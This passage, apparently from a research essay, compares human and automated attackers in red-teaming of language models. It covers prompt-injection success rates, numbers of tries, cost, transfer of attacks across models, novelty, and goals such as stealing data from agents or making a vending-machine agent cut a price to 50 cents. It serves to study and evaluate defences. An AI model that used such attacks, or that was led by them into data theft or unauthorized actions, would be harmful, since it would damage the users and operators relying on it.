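| Claude Haiku 4.5 | as text | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | as an image | 0.8% | 9.5% |

Without a defence, Claude Haiku rarely failed against the fixed attacks but failed almost every time against attackers who could adapt. The columns don't cover exactly the same tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

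Pooling is a sensible way to test a defence, because a real attacker could use whichever method works, but it hides which attacker found what. Adding attackers can raise a pooled rate but not lower it, so the 31.0% could come mostly from the experts, mostly from the programs, or from both finding the same weaknesses. The experts also attacked only the banking tasks, while the programs attacked other tasks too. The pooled results show that the defence withstood a mixed team better than plain text did, but not whether the programs alone would have been enough.

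### Number of tries and cost

The best-measured difference is the number of tries. Nasr and colleagues' search program could make 800 queries per scenario. When it succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. In the human competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, participants averaged 585 attempts each, spread across many models and scenarios. The crowd's successes grew roughly in line with its attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

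Cost is harder to compare. The prize money in that competition came to less than $5 per success, but this leaves out the cost of running the event and most of the value of participants' time. The experts who tested Pictionary cost about $139 an hour. Most of GPT-Red's cost was for training, which OpenAI could spread over every later test.

Smaller automated attackers are cheap to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) offers an example from ordinary computer security, where language models broke into the same vulnerable system in 400 runs. They typically took their first successful step in about 30 seconds and completed a full assessment in minutes. Programs now plausibly cost less than experts per broken target, but to establish this, researchers would need to have both attack the same targets and count every expense.

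### Spread of skill

Human attackers vary widely, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these families each came from a single person. The largest family worked on 21 of 41 behaviours and 9 models, so a test without its author could have made those models look considerably safer.

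Automated attackers also differ from one another. In the 400-run experiment, Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into the system in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took a different path in 98 of 100 runs, while Flash-Lite was more likely to miss routes that require combining information from several services. If runs are independent, three GPT-4o-mini runs would have a 91% chance of at least one full break-in, compared with 85% for a single Flash-Lite run. GPT-4o-mini may therefore be more useful to a tester who wants to find many weaknesses, even though it succeeds less often per run.

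A tester can repeat a test under the same conditions much more easily with a program than with a particular person. It is still unknown whether a collection of different programs would cover the same range of attacks as a crowd of people.

### Learning across targets

Both kinds of attacker can use what they learn from one target against the next. Competition participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

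Someone testing several models may therefore learn more from one successful attack on the strongest model than from many on the weakest. The replays also showed that many attacks did not work every time, even on the model they had originally broken.

Wallace and colleagues tested learning across targets more directly. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each worked through ten tasks that involved stealing data from an agent, and could choose which task to attack next and apply what they had learned. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept succeeding. The size of GPT-Red's advantage is uncertain because each attacker had only three runs, but its direction fits the paper's other results.

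An early version of GPT-Red also learned to tailor its attacks. After it trained against nine defenders, attacks it found for one often failed on the others. As described in the earlier games, this is a response to the particular defence rather than a fixed preference. These experiments measure learning in people and programs separately. To show which learns faster across targets, an experiment would have to start both with the same experience and give them the same feedback.

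### Novelty

It is reasonable to caution that people may find new classes of attack, but nobody has yet measured how often they do so compared with a program like GPT-Red. It is also hard to establish what counts as new. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a novel class of attack that succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues add that other researchers independently found the same class at about the same time.

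Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy of the same name as the most successful in their human competition, where it worked in 4.3% of 13,878 uses. The two success rates are not comparable, because OpenAI's figure refers to attacks placed directly in the conversation, while the competition's attacks were hidden in outside material. But people were evidently using the idea by late 2025, so the strategy is weak evidence that the program finds strategies people miss. It also doesn't show that people find strategies the program misses.

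Automated attackers have long been criticized for repeating themselves, and training them against a wider range of defenders partly addresses this. In early trials, attackers trained against a single defender settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training against several defenders with different strengths made them more varied. This comparison was only between programs, so it doesn't show how their range compares with that of a large group of people.

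### Choice of goal

In all these competitions, the organisers set the attacker's goals. Dziemian and colleagues gave participants the exact harmful action for each scenario, and GPT-Red received its goals the same way. Even in GPT-Red's most realistic test, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, the researchers chose the three objectives. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then achieved all three on the real system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The test showed that GPT-Red could reach the goals it was given, but not whether it would have chosen the same goals as a thief or a bored employee.

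Human participants could move freely between scenarios and models, but the organisers hid the models' names, and prizes affected where people spent their time. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about which systems criminals would attack.

The earlier experiments give reason to doubt that a program can stand in for human attackers. The gate players avoided guards more than their payoffs justified, and the puzzle solvers kept returning to puzzles they had failed. There is no obvious reason to expect the same habits in a program rewarded only for successful attacks, though one trained on human writing might have picked up some of them. Both possibilities are conjecture, but an experimenter could test them by letting people and a program choose among the same targets, with the same payoffs and number of tries, then changing the defence to see whether their choices move in the same direction.
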